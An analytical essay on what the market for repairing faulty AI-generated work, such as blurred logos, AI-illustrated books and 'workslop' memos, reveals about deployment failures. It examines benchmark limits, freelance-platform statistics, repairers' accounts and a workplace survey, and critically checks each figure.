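# What the market for repairing AI-generated work reveals about deployment failures

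## What repair of AI-generated work is, and what benchmarks measure

Repair of AI-generated work is human work that makes a faulty AI-generated product usable or removes the harm it did. A designer might redraw a blurred logo for a fee, an analyst might fix a colleague's AI-written spreadsheet as part of a salaried job, and a judge might discover that a brief relies on an invented case without anyone having ordered that service. Each is repairing a deliverable, a finished piece of work that one person hands to another for use. Observable repair demand consists of job listings, searches and contracts for repair work. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) reported that this demand is growing.

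Repair of AI-generated work is of interest beyond the trade itself because it happens after testing. Developers and buyers compare AI models largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading. A fault that somebody has to repair got past those tests, or past the people who should have acted on the results. This raises the questions of which failures in real use benchmarks miss, and whether the amount of repair can measure how often AI fails once people rely on it.

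### A logo on its way to the printer

OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, a manual for the company's image generator, includes a prompt for the logo of an imaginary bakery, Field & Flour. The prompt specifies a warm, simple mark in flat shapes, legible at small and large sizes, on a transparent background with generous padding. Suppose a real baker uses the prompt with the example's settings and gets a PNG file 1,024 pixels wide and 1,536 high. The logo looks finished on a phone and works on the shop's website. The baker then sends the same file to a print shop for a run of cotton bags.

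A PNG file stores a picture as a grid with a fixed number of coloured dots. *Preparing Your Files for Print*, a checklist from UT Austin's print shop, sets a minimum of 300 dots per inch for photographs and 1,200 for line art, such as logos, that is stored as a grid. A file 1,024 dots wide can therefore be printed about 3.4 inches wide at the photograph standard, but only about 0.85 inches wide at the line-art standard. The logo itself is even smaller because the file includes padding around it. Printed ten inches wide on cotton, the file supplies roughly 102 dots per inch, and the edges blur. The shop also asks for colours in CMYK, the four inks of a press, whereas screens mix red, green and blue light. It advises customers to avoid PNG altogether.

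So the same file works on the website but is defective when printed on the bag. ISTQB, which maintains a standard vocabulary for software testers, defines a defect as a deficiency that keeps a work product from meeting its requirements. The print shop knew the requirements for the press, the ink and the width in inches, but the baker didn't know them and the prompt didn't mention them.

The baker could have avoided most of the trouble by requesting an SVG file, which OpenAI says the generator can also produce. SVG stores shapes as mathematical paths, so it scales to any size. A small job might still remain, because UT Austin accepts SVG for promotional items but warns that its colours need converting for print orders. A designer would know all this, but the baker used an AI tool instead and had nobody to ask.

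The first person to encounter the fault is probably whoever opens the file at the print shop. According to Bright FBS's *AI Designs Supplied To Us*, a British printer's notice to its customers, AI designs usually arrive at low resolution, in screen colours and without the extra margin that allows for trimming, so a designer has to check them and rebuild them where necessary. The baker may pay the shop for this or look for help online. Fiverr's *I will fix, clean up, and vectorise your ai logo designs* offers this service, and Freelancer's *refine generated logos*, a listing for work on three AI-generated logos, received a bid of 299 US dollars for delivery in six days. If the shop prints the file without comment, the bakery's customers will be the next to encounter the fault.

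### What becomes of a faulty deliverable

The blurred logo is a deployment failure, meaning a fault in AI output that reaches real use rather than appearing only in a test. Hiring someone to repair it is one of seven possible outcomes.

| What happens | Who bears the cost | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the fault | Whoever relies on the work, often unknowingly | None, unless a later audit finds it |
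| The user notices and tolerates it | The user and the audience, in lower quality | Almost none |
| The user throws the work away | The user, in lost time | Almost none |
| Someone redoes the work from scratch | The user or employer, who pays for the job twice | Perhaps a timesheet or a new commission, often with no mention of AI |
| Someone corrects it in house | The employer, in staff hours | Little, except where software keeps a history of changes; surveys can ask |
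| A paid repairer corrects it | The client, in fees | A listing, a contract, an invoice, sometimes a review |
| An outsider such as a judge or editor corrects it | The outsider, in time; the person who submitted the work, in penalties or reputation | Often a public one: a decision, a correction notice, an edit history |

Repair in the full sense means that a colleague, a hired worker or an outsider corrects the work. Repairing and redoing can overlap, though. A designer who turns a blurred logo into clean vector paths may end up redrawing every line.

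Manufacturers have long sorted such costs by when the defect is found. The American Society for Quality's *Cost of Quality (COQ)* defines internal failure costs, such as scrap and rework, as those from defects that a firm finds before the customer receives the product. External failure costs, such as complaints and returns, come from defects found afterwards. The baker loses one evening if they spot the blur before ordering, and is left with a box of useless bags if not. The scheme also includes appraisal costs, the costs of checking, which apply to sound work as well as faulty work because the checker does not know in advance which is which. A firm that reads every AI-written report before sending it out therefore pays for unreliability even in a month when it repairs nothing.

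The table also shows why repairs are hard to count. Outcomes leave good records when somebody hires, sues or publishes, and those are probably not the most common outcomes. The number of faults in any record depends first on the detection rate, which is the share of faulty deliverables whose fault somebody notices. It also depends on reporting lag. A court may rule on a brief months after a lawyer filed it, which makes recent periods look better than they were.

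Even a complete count of repairs would not give a failure rate, because that also requires the total amount of AI-assisted work. Ten thousand repaired logos would be alarming out of fifty thousand but trivial out of a billion. If repairs doubled, it could mean that AI got worse or that twice as many people used it. Aviation has had this problem for decades. NASA collects voluntary incident reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA itself warns that these reports cannot establish a total frequency or a stable trend.

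### How a benchmark works

Benchmarks have a known number of tasks, so failures can be reported as a rate, which is a large part of their appeal. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct if it equals the one in the key.

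Running a benchmark takes three steps. The model answers every item. A grader marks each answer, and the grader may be a program that compares strings, a second AI model or a person. Then the evaluator averages the marks. With N items and a mark *s* of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

A model that gets 450 of 500 items right scores 90 percent.

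Reading that figure as a statement about work in general, as people want to do, requires an argument. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. A still broader claim is that the score reflects the ability in the benchmark's name. Construct validity is how well a score supports such a claim. Where it is low, Bean and colleagues write, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

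A high score also need not mean usable work, because an exam question usually has one requirement, the right answer, while a deliverable has many and may be useless if any of them fails. Suppose a logo must satisfy ten requirements, and the generator meets each of them 95 percent of the time, independently of the rest. It will meet all ten in 0.95¹⁰ of cases, or about 60 percent. Real requirements are not independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but a user who needs the whole logo to work will generally rate the generator lower than someone who scores each requirement separately. *Graphic-Design-Bench* (2026) points out that in a real design workflow, an almost-right suggestion is often worse than no suggestion, because the designer must stop, find the error, correct it and evaluate the result again.

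### Four ways a failure reaches users

Software testers call a fault that testing misses an escaped defect. They measure how well a round of testing performs with the defect detection percentage, which ISTQB defines as the number of defects the testing finds, divided by that number plus the defects anyone finds later by other means. If testers find 40 defects and users report 10, the percentage is 80. The measure leaves out defects that nobody has noticed, so if the program contains another 50 of those, testing found only 40 percent of the total.

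By analogy, an escaped failure is a deployment failure that the benchmarks for that kind of work did not reveal. The analogy is loose in one respect, since a software tester examines the program that will ship, whereas a benchmark tests a model on tasks that more or less resemble those users will give it.

Sometimes nobody tested the task at all. A benchmark's items are a small sample, and the people who assemble it often choose items that are easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues cite questions reused from a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Those questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed, all from conferences up to 2024, included complete real-world tasks. Better sampling would help, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes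 that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system might later fail.

In other cases the benchmark includes the right task, but the grader does not check the property that fails. Testers call this a *false negative result*, ISTQB's term for a result that misses a defect. For example, *DOGS* (2026), a paper on generating logos, grades the output on whether the subject is recognisable, on professional aesthetics, and on diversity across several renderings of one brief. The baker's PNG could do well on all three and still print blurred on a bag.

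Legal work is a more serious example. Language models hallucinate, meaning they present false or invented statements as fact. A brief may cite a case that does not exist, which courts have now seen many times, or cite a real case for a claim it does not support. A grader that compares only the brief's conclusion with a reference answer will miss both errors.

Chance accounts for another kind of escape: the model usually succeeds at the task and now and then fails. AI models generally produce a somewhat different answer on each run, and an average over single runs conceals the difference between a task the model has mastered and one it mostly gets right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, separate the two by running each prompt *n* times and counting the correct answers, *c*. From these they compute the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and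 the chance that all *k* do:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Take six runs with five correct. The ordinary single-run score is 5/6, or 83 percent. Any four runs drawn from the six include at least one success, so pass@4 is 100 percent. But of the 15 ways to draw four runs, only 5 avoid the failed one, so the chance that all four succeed is 33 percent. One model on one prompt thus earns 100, 83 or 33, depending on the question the evaluator had in mind. The gap can be wide on ordinary office work too. The best agent in *CoworkerBench* (2026) solved 84 percent of tasks at least once in three runs, and 50 percent every time. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in steps, using software tools.)

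Users also care whether they can predict which tasks an agent will fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this with a consistency score, the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and never the other two has an accuracy of 80 percent, as does an agent that completes every task eight times in ten, but the first has a consistency score of 1 and the second 0.36. Users of the first agent can learn which two tasks to do themselves, while users of the second have to check everything. Rabanser and colleagues also note that accuracy doesn't distinguish between a harmless formatting error and a deleted file.

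Such failures can be called escaped because they may occur on tasks the model passed when somebody tested it. A score of 97 percent implies three failures in a hundred, but the average doesn't show that they may fall on those tasks.

In the remaining route, developers had measured the weakness and users could have known about it, but nobody checked the output. This can happen even when the benchmark has no flaw. OpenAI tells users of its image generator to check spelling and legibility, verify the labels in diagrams, and check each number on a generated slide, including any percentage the model has added. If the baker prints five hundred menus offering "sourdoug", that is a deployment failure that somebody will have to repair, but it is not strictly an escaped failure, a term that covers only untested tasks, faults outside the grader's criteria and occasional lapses. Better benchmarks could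 expose more escaped failures, but they would not have prevented the error on the menus. A designer hired to correct the spelling has little reason to record which kind of failure it was.

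## Freelance platforms: what the listings count and what repairers report

Freelance platforms hold the most accessible records of paid repair. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes such a platform as a spot market for short-term, usually remote projects. A client posts a job at a fixed or hourly price, freelancers bid for it, and after negotiation the client hires one or more of them. Clients can also search for a seller without posting a job. A platform may therefore record one repair job, such as fixing a blurred logo, as a search, a listing or a contract, and sometimes as all three.

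On 2 September 2026 the Guardian published figures from three platforms that each measured something different. As Southern relays them, Freelancer.com's listings for correcting AI-generated work rose 87 percent between August 2025 and June 2026, with a count of 10,760. Upwork's "AI remediation" jobs, which involve fixing AI output, rose 70 percent in a year. Searches on Fiverr for "AI cleanup" services grew more than twentyfold from 2023 to 2026. Only Freelancer.com gave a number of jobs along with its growth rate, so twentyfold growth on Fiverr could mean a rise from 50 searches to 1,000, or from 50,000 to a million.

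### Is 10,760 a total or a level?

Retellings of the Guardian's article differ on what the 10,760 refers to. Guillaud (2026), in *Les nettoyeurs de résultats d’IA*, translates the passage as a rise of 87 percent "pour atteindre 10 760 annonces" (to reach 10,760 listings). That sounds like a level, such as the number of listings posted in the last month. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Компанії наймають фрилансерів виправляти помилки ШІ* (2026), reports that 10,760 listings appeared between August and June, which is a total. Southern uses both wordings.

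The size of the marketplace makes it far more likely that 10,760 is an eleven-month total than a monthly figure. Edison Investment Research reports 171,000 new projects on Freelancer.com in the third quarter of 2025 and 142,000 in the fourth, or about 52,000 a month. If 10,760 were a monthly figure, a fifth of new projects would have been requests to fix AI errors. As an eleven-month total, it would be a little under 2 percent of new projects, assuming clients posted at the same rate throughout.

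The 87 percent increase is also ambiguous. It may compare June with August, in which case the monthly count rose from about 680 to about 1,275 if growth was steady. Or it may compare the whole eleven months with the eleven before, which would have had about 5,750 listings. If it compares only two months, an unusually quiet August or busy June could account for much of the increase.

InternetUA also reports 8.3-fold growth since 2023 in repairs for software and web development, and 7.9-fold growth for images, video and other creative work. It names no platform for either figure, and neither Southern nor Guillaud includes them, although both summarise the same Guardian article. The figures may come from a genuine dataset, but nobody can tell what they count without knowing whose it is, so they are best left out of the evidence.

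### What a keyword count catches

Freelancer.com counted listings with phrases such as "correct AI", "AI hallucination" and "AI error". Clients may use these phrases for reasons other than repairing AI-generated work. Someone whose customer-service chatbot keeps crashing could post a job about an "AI error" that is ordinary software maintenance. A company that trains language models might hire people to correct AI answers and use the corrections as training material. In graphic design, the largest category in the count, "AI" can also refer to the file format of Adobe Illustrator, a program many designers use to draw logos. A client whose .ai file won't open might describe the problem as an "AI error". Southern mentions no manual check to remove such listings.

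Keyword matching also misses repairs, probably many of them. Clients tend to describe what they want, such as a sharper logo or a text that sounds natural, and don't need to explain how the faulty version was made. The listing for three AI-generated logos that drew a $299 bid is titled "refine generated logos", which contains none of the phrases above. Some clients may prefer not to mention AI, and finding listings in Spanish or Hindi would require search phrases in those languages.

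The growth figure would be unaffected if both kinds of error stayed constant, but the vocabulary has changed along with the technology. A client who asked for "proofreading" in 2023 might ask in 2026 for someone to remove AI errors from similar text, so some of the 87 percent reflects a change in what people call the job.

An outside researcher could check how much this matters. *The Invisible Hand* (2025), for instance, examines how often clients mention generative AI in more than 1.8 million Freelancer.com posts from January 2022 onward. Reading a few hundred posts that match the repair phrases, and a few hundred design and writing posts that don't, would give a rough estimate of both errors.

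The other two platforms' figures are harder to interpret. Upwork gives no starting number for its 70 percent and no published rule for what makes a job "remediation". Fiverr's figure counts searches, and one client may search ten times and buy nothing. Sellers may also search to see what their competitors charge. "AI cleanup" could also mean using AI to clean up a photo or a noisy recording. Few people would have typed the phrase in 2023, so even a small increase in searches would produce a large multiple.

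### What the platforms gain from the story

These companies make money when people hire freelancers, and investors have reason to wonder whether AI will stop people hiring them. Freelancer's *Interim Report* (2026) shows that the value of work on its marketplace fell 20 percent in the first half of 2026 and that marketplace revenue fell 23 percent, or about 15 percent after adjusting for exchange rates. The company mostly blames technical problems: a new login procedure that put off returning users, lost traffic from a search engine, and disruption to its recruiter service. Thompson (2026), in *Freelancer*, an analyst's note that the company paid for, also blames failed card payments and thinks that AI-written search summaries probably reduced traffic.

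Platforms in that position have reason to welcome news that AI creates work for freelancers, and they chose which internal figures to give the newspaper. That does not make the 87 percent false. Matt Barrie, who told the Guardian that preparing AI drafts for commercial use can be "incredibly time-consuming", is Freelancer's chairman and chief executive. He may well be right, and other people's accounts support him.

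In October 2025 Upwork (2025) attributed a 29 percent rise in demand for translation and localisation to businesses hiring people to correct "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Its press release listed copywriting, up 12 percent, and quality assurance testing, up 9 percent, under the same heading. The figures compare new US contracts from 1 to 24 September with those from the same days in August. They are weak evidence of demand for repair, because the release does not separate correcting machine translations from translating documents from scratch, and hiring may pick up after the summer anyway. Monthly figures like these also fluctuate widely. In the same release, project management contracts among small and medium-sized firms grew 102 percent.

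Vollna, a firm that tracks Upwork, counted 20 percent fewer translation posts on the platform over 2025 as a whole, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Vollna's number and Upwork's can both be right, since Vollna counted posts over a year and Upwork counted US contracts over a few weeks. But a reader who saw only the press release would think demand for translators was booming.

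Journalists also sometimes confuse new work with repair. SA Observer cites a 250 percent jump on Fiverr in demand for niche creative jobs, such as watercolour illustrations for children's books, as confirmation that AI cleanup is becoming an industry. Some of these jobs may come from clients whom AI has disappointed, but they are new commissions rather than repairs to AI pictures.

### Repair beside the rest of the freelance market

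Ordinary freelance work shrank while repair listings grew. The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 study in *Management Science* by Demirci and colleagues, who compared posts for the kinds of work most exposed to automation with posts for less exposed work. Southern reports that within eight months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, posts for the most exposed writing and coding jobs had fallen 21 percent relative to the less exposed group. Posts for image creation fell 17 percent after image generators arrived. The comparison is meant to remove influences that affect all freelance work, such as a weak economy, so the raw number of posts may have changed by more or less than 21 percent.

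More recent counts also show declines, though without a comparison group. Vollna examined over 2.2 million Upwork posts from 2025, and Huxiu reports that 11 of Upwork's 12 main categories declined. Writing fell 32 percent, and IT and networking fell 27 percent. In the first half of 2026 the whole market fell another 19.1 percent, and entry-level posts fell 29.3 percent. Upwork's managers acknowledged on an earnings call that AI was hurting contracts worth 500 dollars or less. Huxiu's explanation is that such contracts cover posters, product descriptions and routine translations, which clients can now attempt themselves.

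Many repair jobs probably begin when customers try to do the work themselves with AI. Barrie told the Guardian that many of these customers are entrepreneurs or small firms that made a first version with AI and then got stuck. So some of the small commissions that freelancers lose to AI come back later as repair jobs.

Repair work makes up for little of the decline in new projects, at least on Freelancer.com. Clients posted 142,000 new projects there in the last quarter of 2025, down from 173,000 a year earlier, according to Edison Investment Research. That quarterly drop of 31,000 is nearly three times the number of repair listings counted over eleven months. The platform's technical problems account for some of the drop, and the keyword count surely misses some repairs. Even so, repairs would have to be several times more common than the count suggests to make up the difference.

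Upwork's 70 percent rise could mean that repair became more common or less common, depending on what it is compared with. If it covered the same period as Vollna's 19.1 percent fall in all posts, repair's share of the market roughly doubled (1.70 / 0.809 ≈ 2.1). But Upwork (2026) also reported that the top skills tied to applying AI, such as AI video editing and chatbot development, grew 109 percent in a year. Relative to those, repair shrank by about a fifth (1.70 / 2.09 ≈ 0.81). Neither ratio is very reliable, because the periods and units don't match, and neither accounts for the large amount of AI-assisted work that people do outside Upwork.

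### What a repair pays

The interviews are more informative about individual jobs. Journalists sought out freelancers who had this experience, and the freelancers reported their own hours and fees, so the interviews are evidence of what happens but not of how often it happens.

Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, told the Guardian about a client whose children's book had 13 to 15 pictures made with AI. The client wanted all of them fixed for roughly $500 and thought each would take about 15 minutes. Van Linda, who charges $65 an hour, turned the job down.

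| Time per illustration | Total hours | Implied pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (the client's estimate) | 3.25–3.75 | $133–154 |
| 1 hour | 13–15 | $33–38 |
| 2 hours | 26–30 | $17–19 |
| 3 hours | 39–45 | $11–13 |

The client thought the offer was generous, at more than twice Van Linda's usual rate, but the two disagreed about how many hours the job would take. At 65 dollars an hour, 500 dollars would pay for roughly half an hour per picture, so the job would have been worth taking only if the faults were slight.

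The longer times in the table come from Nathan McConnell, a multimedia editor who freelances on the side. A customer brought him around 100 AI-generated images for a tarot deck, with extra fingers and figures with two left feet. Each card took two to three hours to fix in Photoshop. A children's book may be easier or harder to repair than a tarot deck, so the last two rows only illustrate what Van Linda might have faced.

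McConnell's fee is not public, so the hourly rate can't be calculated. If every card needed the same attention, the deck took 200 to 300 hours, or five to seven and a half working weeks. At Van Linda's rate, that would cost 13,000 to 19,500 dollars. The average project on Freelancer.com was worth 413 dollars, according to Freelancer (2026). A client with that budget would be offering one to two dollars an hour for the deck.

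Clients badly misjudge how long repairs take because a picture with one bad hand looks almost finished, and it's natural to price the job by the size of the flaw. Even a small flaw can take a long time to fix because a generated image usually arrives as a single flat layer. To remove a sixth finger, the editor has to paint whatever lies behind it, matching the light and texture of the rest. An illustrator who had drawn the page would have kept the hand and the background on separate layers and could change one without touching the other.

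Lisa, a graphic designer from Spain who gave the Guardian only her first name, used to design logos and packaging from scratch. Most of her requests are now for repairs, which pay very little and sometimes take longer than a new design. According to Guillaud, she has lost 60 to 70 percent of her annual income. That figure includes both the loss of her original commissions and the lower pay for the repairs that replaced them, so it doesn't measure how much less a repair pays than a new design. Freelance Informer's *AI F*ups*, which draws on reporting by the news site Futurism, also describes repairers earning a fraction of their former pay.

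OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, compares AI-related freelance jobs with other jobs in the same line of work and the same month. AI-related posts had fixed budgets about 52 percent higher, but posted hourly rates only 1.5 percent higher, according to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). In a separate sample of hourly contracts, AI-related jobs took about 41 percent more hours over the first 90 days. The larger budgets thus seem to pay mostly for more work, which suggests that freelancers should look closely at a large fixed fee. The category includes building chatbots and much else besides repair, so these figures don't show what repair work pays.

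Low offers may also reflect how clients choose whom to hire. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win in a quarter from their profile, work history, ratings and posted hourly rate, and measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's launch, signs of skill and experience lost about 7.8 percent of their importance in the categories most exposed to AI, relative to work with no exposure, while price gained about 1.1 percent. The shifts are modest, but they were still growing at the end of the period, and demand also moved towards cheaper workers. Siddiq and Zhang think clients may have come to believe that AI evens out the quality of freelancers'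 work.

Clients are probably making a mistake if they carry that attitude over to repairs. They pay a repairer to spot what the AI got wrong and fix it, and repairers vary a great deal in how well they do this. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *The winners and losers of generative AI in the freelance job market*, Maria del Rio-Chanona, one of the researchers, says that demand moves away from experts where AI can substitute for a skill, but may move towards greater expertise where AI complements it. Repair looks like a complementary skill, but the prices in the interviews suggest that many clients don't yet treat it as one.

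### The faults, craft by craft

Repairers describe different kinds of faults. Some output is plainly wrong, such as an image of a hand with six fingers. Other output contains no error but sounds like everybody else's, or looks fine but cannot go to print.

| Craft | Reported fault | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Extra fingers, two left feet | Wrong |
| Video | Impossible physics, shadows falling the wrong way | Wrong |
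| Animation | Reworking of another artist's work without permission | Unfit to publish |
| Logos and packaging | Images too blurred to print, mockups that don't work as files | Unfit for production |
| Writing | Invented or mistaken statements | Wrong |
| Writing | Text that clients want "humanised" | Generic |
| Software | Unstable apps, poor recommendations, chatbots that leaked data | Wrong |

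The video and animation faults come from jobs that McConnell refuses, and the logo faults come from Lisa's requests, both described in InternetUA's *Прибиральники ШІ-сміття* (2026). The software faults are those Harsh Kumar told reporters he had been fixing. The evidence for invented statements is thinner because it consists mainly of Freelancer.com's search phrase "AI hallucination". After graphic design, the most common categories in Freelancer.com's count were video editing, proofreading and content writing.

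A benchmark could detect most of the wrong output. A grader can count fingers, and McConnell's customer evidently saw the problem without help. When such a picture reaches an editor, the generator may have failed at a kind of image it usually gets right, or the customer may have known the risk and taken it, so the tarot deck is weak evidence of a gap in the tests. Lisa's blurred files are better evidence because, as with the bakery logo, a grader who judges a logo on a screen has no reason to check whether it will print.

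Benchmarks miss generic writing because they usually grade one answer at a time. A product description may be accurate, fluent and well organised on its own, but have the same cadence as descriptions a shopper has read on twenty other websites. No grader can detect that resemblance from a single text.

"Humanising" is also the category where it's least clear that anything failed. A shop owner may post a humanising job because the copy bores customers, which is a fault in the text. But a student may post the same job to get an essay past an AI detector, and an agency may post it to keep a client from learning how it produced the text, even when the text itself has no fault. A count that includes humanising therefore measures people's wish to hide their use of AI as well as AI's faults, and that wish could persist after the prose improves.

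The software cases raise a different difficulty because they may mix faulty AI-written code with faulty AI products. SA Observer reports that Kumar has fixed unstable apps, rebuilt faulty recommendation systems and replaced AI customer-service chatbots that leaked sensitive data. An app may be unstable because of vibe coding, where someone describes the app to an AI and accepts the code without reviewing it. With a leaking chatbot, the AI is the product itself, and people may have written all the surrounding code. Replacing the chatbot still counts as repair because it removes harm done by a faulty AI product, but it isn't evidence of how well AI writes programs. Code histories, which record every later change, are better evidence of that.

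### Jobs that leave no record of repair

Van Linda turned down the 500-dollar offer, and if the client approached him directly, the job may never have been listed. McConnell also turns work away, and once told a client that a job was "'too' slop" to fix. If those clients had posted their jobs publicly, Freelancer.com's method would have counted the listings, but a count of completed contracts would have left them out. A client who posts again after a refusal may also create two listings for one faulty deck.

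Refusals also skew the contracts that remain, because freelancers decline the hopeless cases. Clients fix the slightest faults themselves or put up with them, so paid repair is mostly of work that needs a professional but can still be saved. If image generators improve so that hopeless pictures become fixable, the number of paid repairs could rise.

Other clients give up on the AI version and start again. Van Linda stopped taking cleanup jobs in late 2025, and told the Guardian that people unhappy with their AI results have since come to him for hand-drawn work. On a platform, such a commission looks like any other request for an illustration, and only the client and perhaps the illustrator know that an AI failure led to it. Some of Fiverr's extra demand for watercolours may also come from failed AI work, but it could equally reflect a change in taste, and the figure doesn't distinguish between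 the two.

Several freelancers report that a repair can take as much work as starting again. If the hours are the same, the client might as well pay for a new picture, with proper layers and no traces of the old mistakes. The failures that are most expensive to fix are therefore among the least likely to appear in records of repair work. Repair appeals to clients when it is much quicker than starting again, or when they wrongly believe it will be.

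If one freelancer refuses a job, another may still well accept the price, since Freelancer says projects on Freelancer.com attracted 54 bids on average in 2025. That person may not do the repair by hand. According to Huxiu, 76 percent of freelancers on Fiverr use AI tools, so some clients who pay for a human touch may be getting work that has been run through AI again. If that introduces new faults, the same deliverable could need another repair.

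### How long repairers expect the work to last

Repairers disagree about the future of the trade. Lisa expects AI to match her at logo and packaging design within "another year or two". Kym Dunbar, an Australian writer and editor, expects most of the humanising work to last five to ten years. McConnell thinks AI will still need human supervision, because it makes mistakes that untrained people can miss. Kumar is confident that long-term software projects will still require people. Some freelancers in Freelance Informer's account suspect they are training their own replacements.

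These forecasts conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of repair. Much of Lisa's work consists of turning blurred pictures into files that a printer can use. A print shop can state its requirements exactly, which gives developers a clear target, so her short forecast is plausible for that part of the job. McConnell's argument is about noticing faults. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to see. A client who cannot see them will either need an expert or go without a repair, in which case demand for repairs would fall even though the faults continued.

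The interviews are also a poor guide to the newest models. Early image generators were notorious for extra fingers, and neither Southern nor InternetUA reports which generator produced the tarot deck or when. Customers may keep images for months before hiring an editor, and people continue to use old tools after better ones come out, so repairs made in 2026 can reflect the faults of 2024 models.

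Freelancer.com sorts its cleanup listings by type of work, so its data could be used to test some of these predictions. If Lisa is right, requests to fix logos should fall by 2028, well before Dunbar's requests to humanise text do. A general decline would be harder to interpret, since clients might have stopped needing repairs, stopped noticing the faults, or started calling the work something else.

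## Surveys of rework inside organisations

Most correction of AI-generated work never becomes a paid cleanup job, because a colleague does it during salaried hours. *AI promised to revolutionize productivity* (MacLellan, 2025) quotes a project manager who received poor AI work from a supervisor. The manager felt uncomfortable asking the supervisor to redo it, and so did the job instead while other projects waited. The employer has no record of that repair, and the supervisor may still believe AI saved time. Surveys are the main evidence on cases like this.

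### The workslop survey

The project manager's story comes from research by BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. They coined the word "workslop" and surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers about it online in August and September 2025. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40 percent had received some in the past month. Respondents estimated that workslop made up 15.4 percent of the work they received, and that each incident took up 1 hour 56 minutes of their time. Fifty-three percent admitted to sending it at least some of the time.

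A second summary, BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, gives slightly different figures of 1,004 workers and 1 hour 51 minutes. It also reports that 54 percent of managers had received workslop, compared with 38.5 percent of non-managers.

The 40 percent and 15.4 percent figures are hard to reconcile. If 15.4 percent is the average across all workers, including the 60 percent who received no workslop, then recipients must have classed an average of 38.5 percent of their incoming work as workslop (15.4 / 0.40), which seems very high. If 15.4 percent is the average among recipients only, the share for the whole workforce is about 6 percent. Respondents may also have had a period longer than a month in mind when they estimated the share.

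These figures are percentages of all work received, including work that people did without AI, so none of them is a failure rate for AI. If half of that work involved AI, 15.4 percent of the total would be about 31 percent of the AI-assisted work.

### From $186 a month to $9 million a year

The researchers combined respondents' time estimates with the salaries they reported, according to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside*, and arrived at a cost of 186 dollars a month for each affected worker. For an organisation of 10,000 people, the annual cost in dollars is then

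$$10{,}000 \times 0.40 \times 186 \times 12 = 8{,}928{,}000$$

BetterUp rounds this to $9 million in one summary and writes "over $9 million" in the other. The second figure is correct if 41 percent of workers are affected, the share The Next Web gives. In the "over $9 million" summary, BetterUp also describes the $186 as a cost per employee, without the word "affected", which taken literally would give a far larger total.

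| Assumption | Annual cost for 10,000 workers |
|---|---|
| 40% affected, $186 a month each | $8.9 million |
| 41% affected, $186 a month each | $9.2 million |
| Every employee costs $186 a month | $22.3 million |
| 40% affected, counting only the extra 20 minutes per incident | $1.5–1.6 million |

The monthly cost depends heavily on the number of incidents. One incident of 1 hour 56 minutes a month would cost 186 dollars only if the worker earned about 96 dollars an hour, or 200,000 dollars a year. At half that pay, it would take two incidents a month to reach 186 dollars. The sum also depends on the share of workers affected staying at 40 percent all year, and on all 10,000 employees resembling the desk workers in the survey. It would be lower for a retailer with thousands of shop assistants.

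The biggest assumption is that all the time spent on workslop is lost. People read colleagues' work, ask questions about it and fill gaps in it whether or not AI produced it. BetterUp says workslop took about 20 minutes longer to deal with than if the sender had done the work personally. In an article by Jacobs for an accountancy magazine, BetterUp's Alex Liebscher makes the comparison with the sender not using AI. On that basis, only 17 or 18 percent of the time is extra, so the 186 dollars falls to between 32 and 34 dollars, and the 9 million to about 1.5 or 1.6 million.

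Even the smaller figure may be too high for the firm as a whole, because the sender presumably saved some time. If the sender finished an hour sooner by using AI and the recipient then spent 20 extra minutes on the result, the firm gained 40 minutes. But the comparison can also mean that the recipient spent 20 minutes longer on the repair than the sender would have needed to do the job properly. The firm then lost those 20 minutes, plus whatever time the sender spent on the AI version.

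BetterUp's figure of 9 million dollars is not a minimum, because it counts all the handling time and subtracts nothing for the time that human work would have taken. BetterUp describes it as a floor because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover. Those losses may be real, since 42 percent of recipients saw the sender as less trustworthy.

### What respondents were judging

The survey's definition of workslop as content that "masquerades as good work" includes a judgement that the work is bad. A respondent who has just read it can easily think of a bad memo and may blame AI because of the style. MacLellan mentions stuffy words such as "underscore" and many em-dashes as familiar signs of AI, but people also write that way unaided. Respondents may also not suspect AI in good AI-assisted work, or may think a polished report is good because they missed a wrong total.

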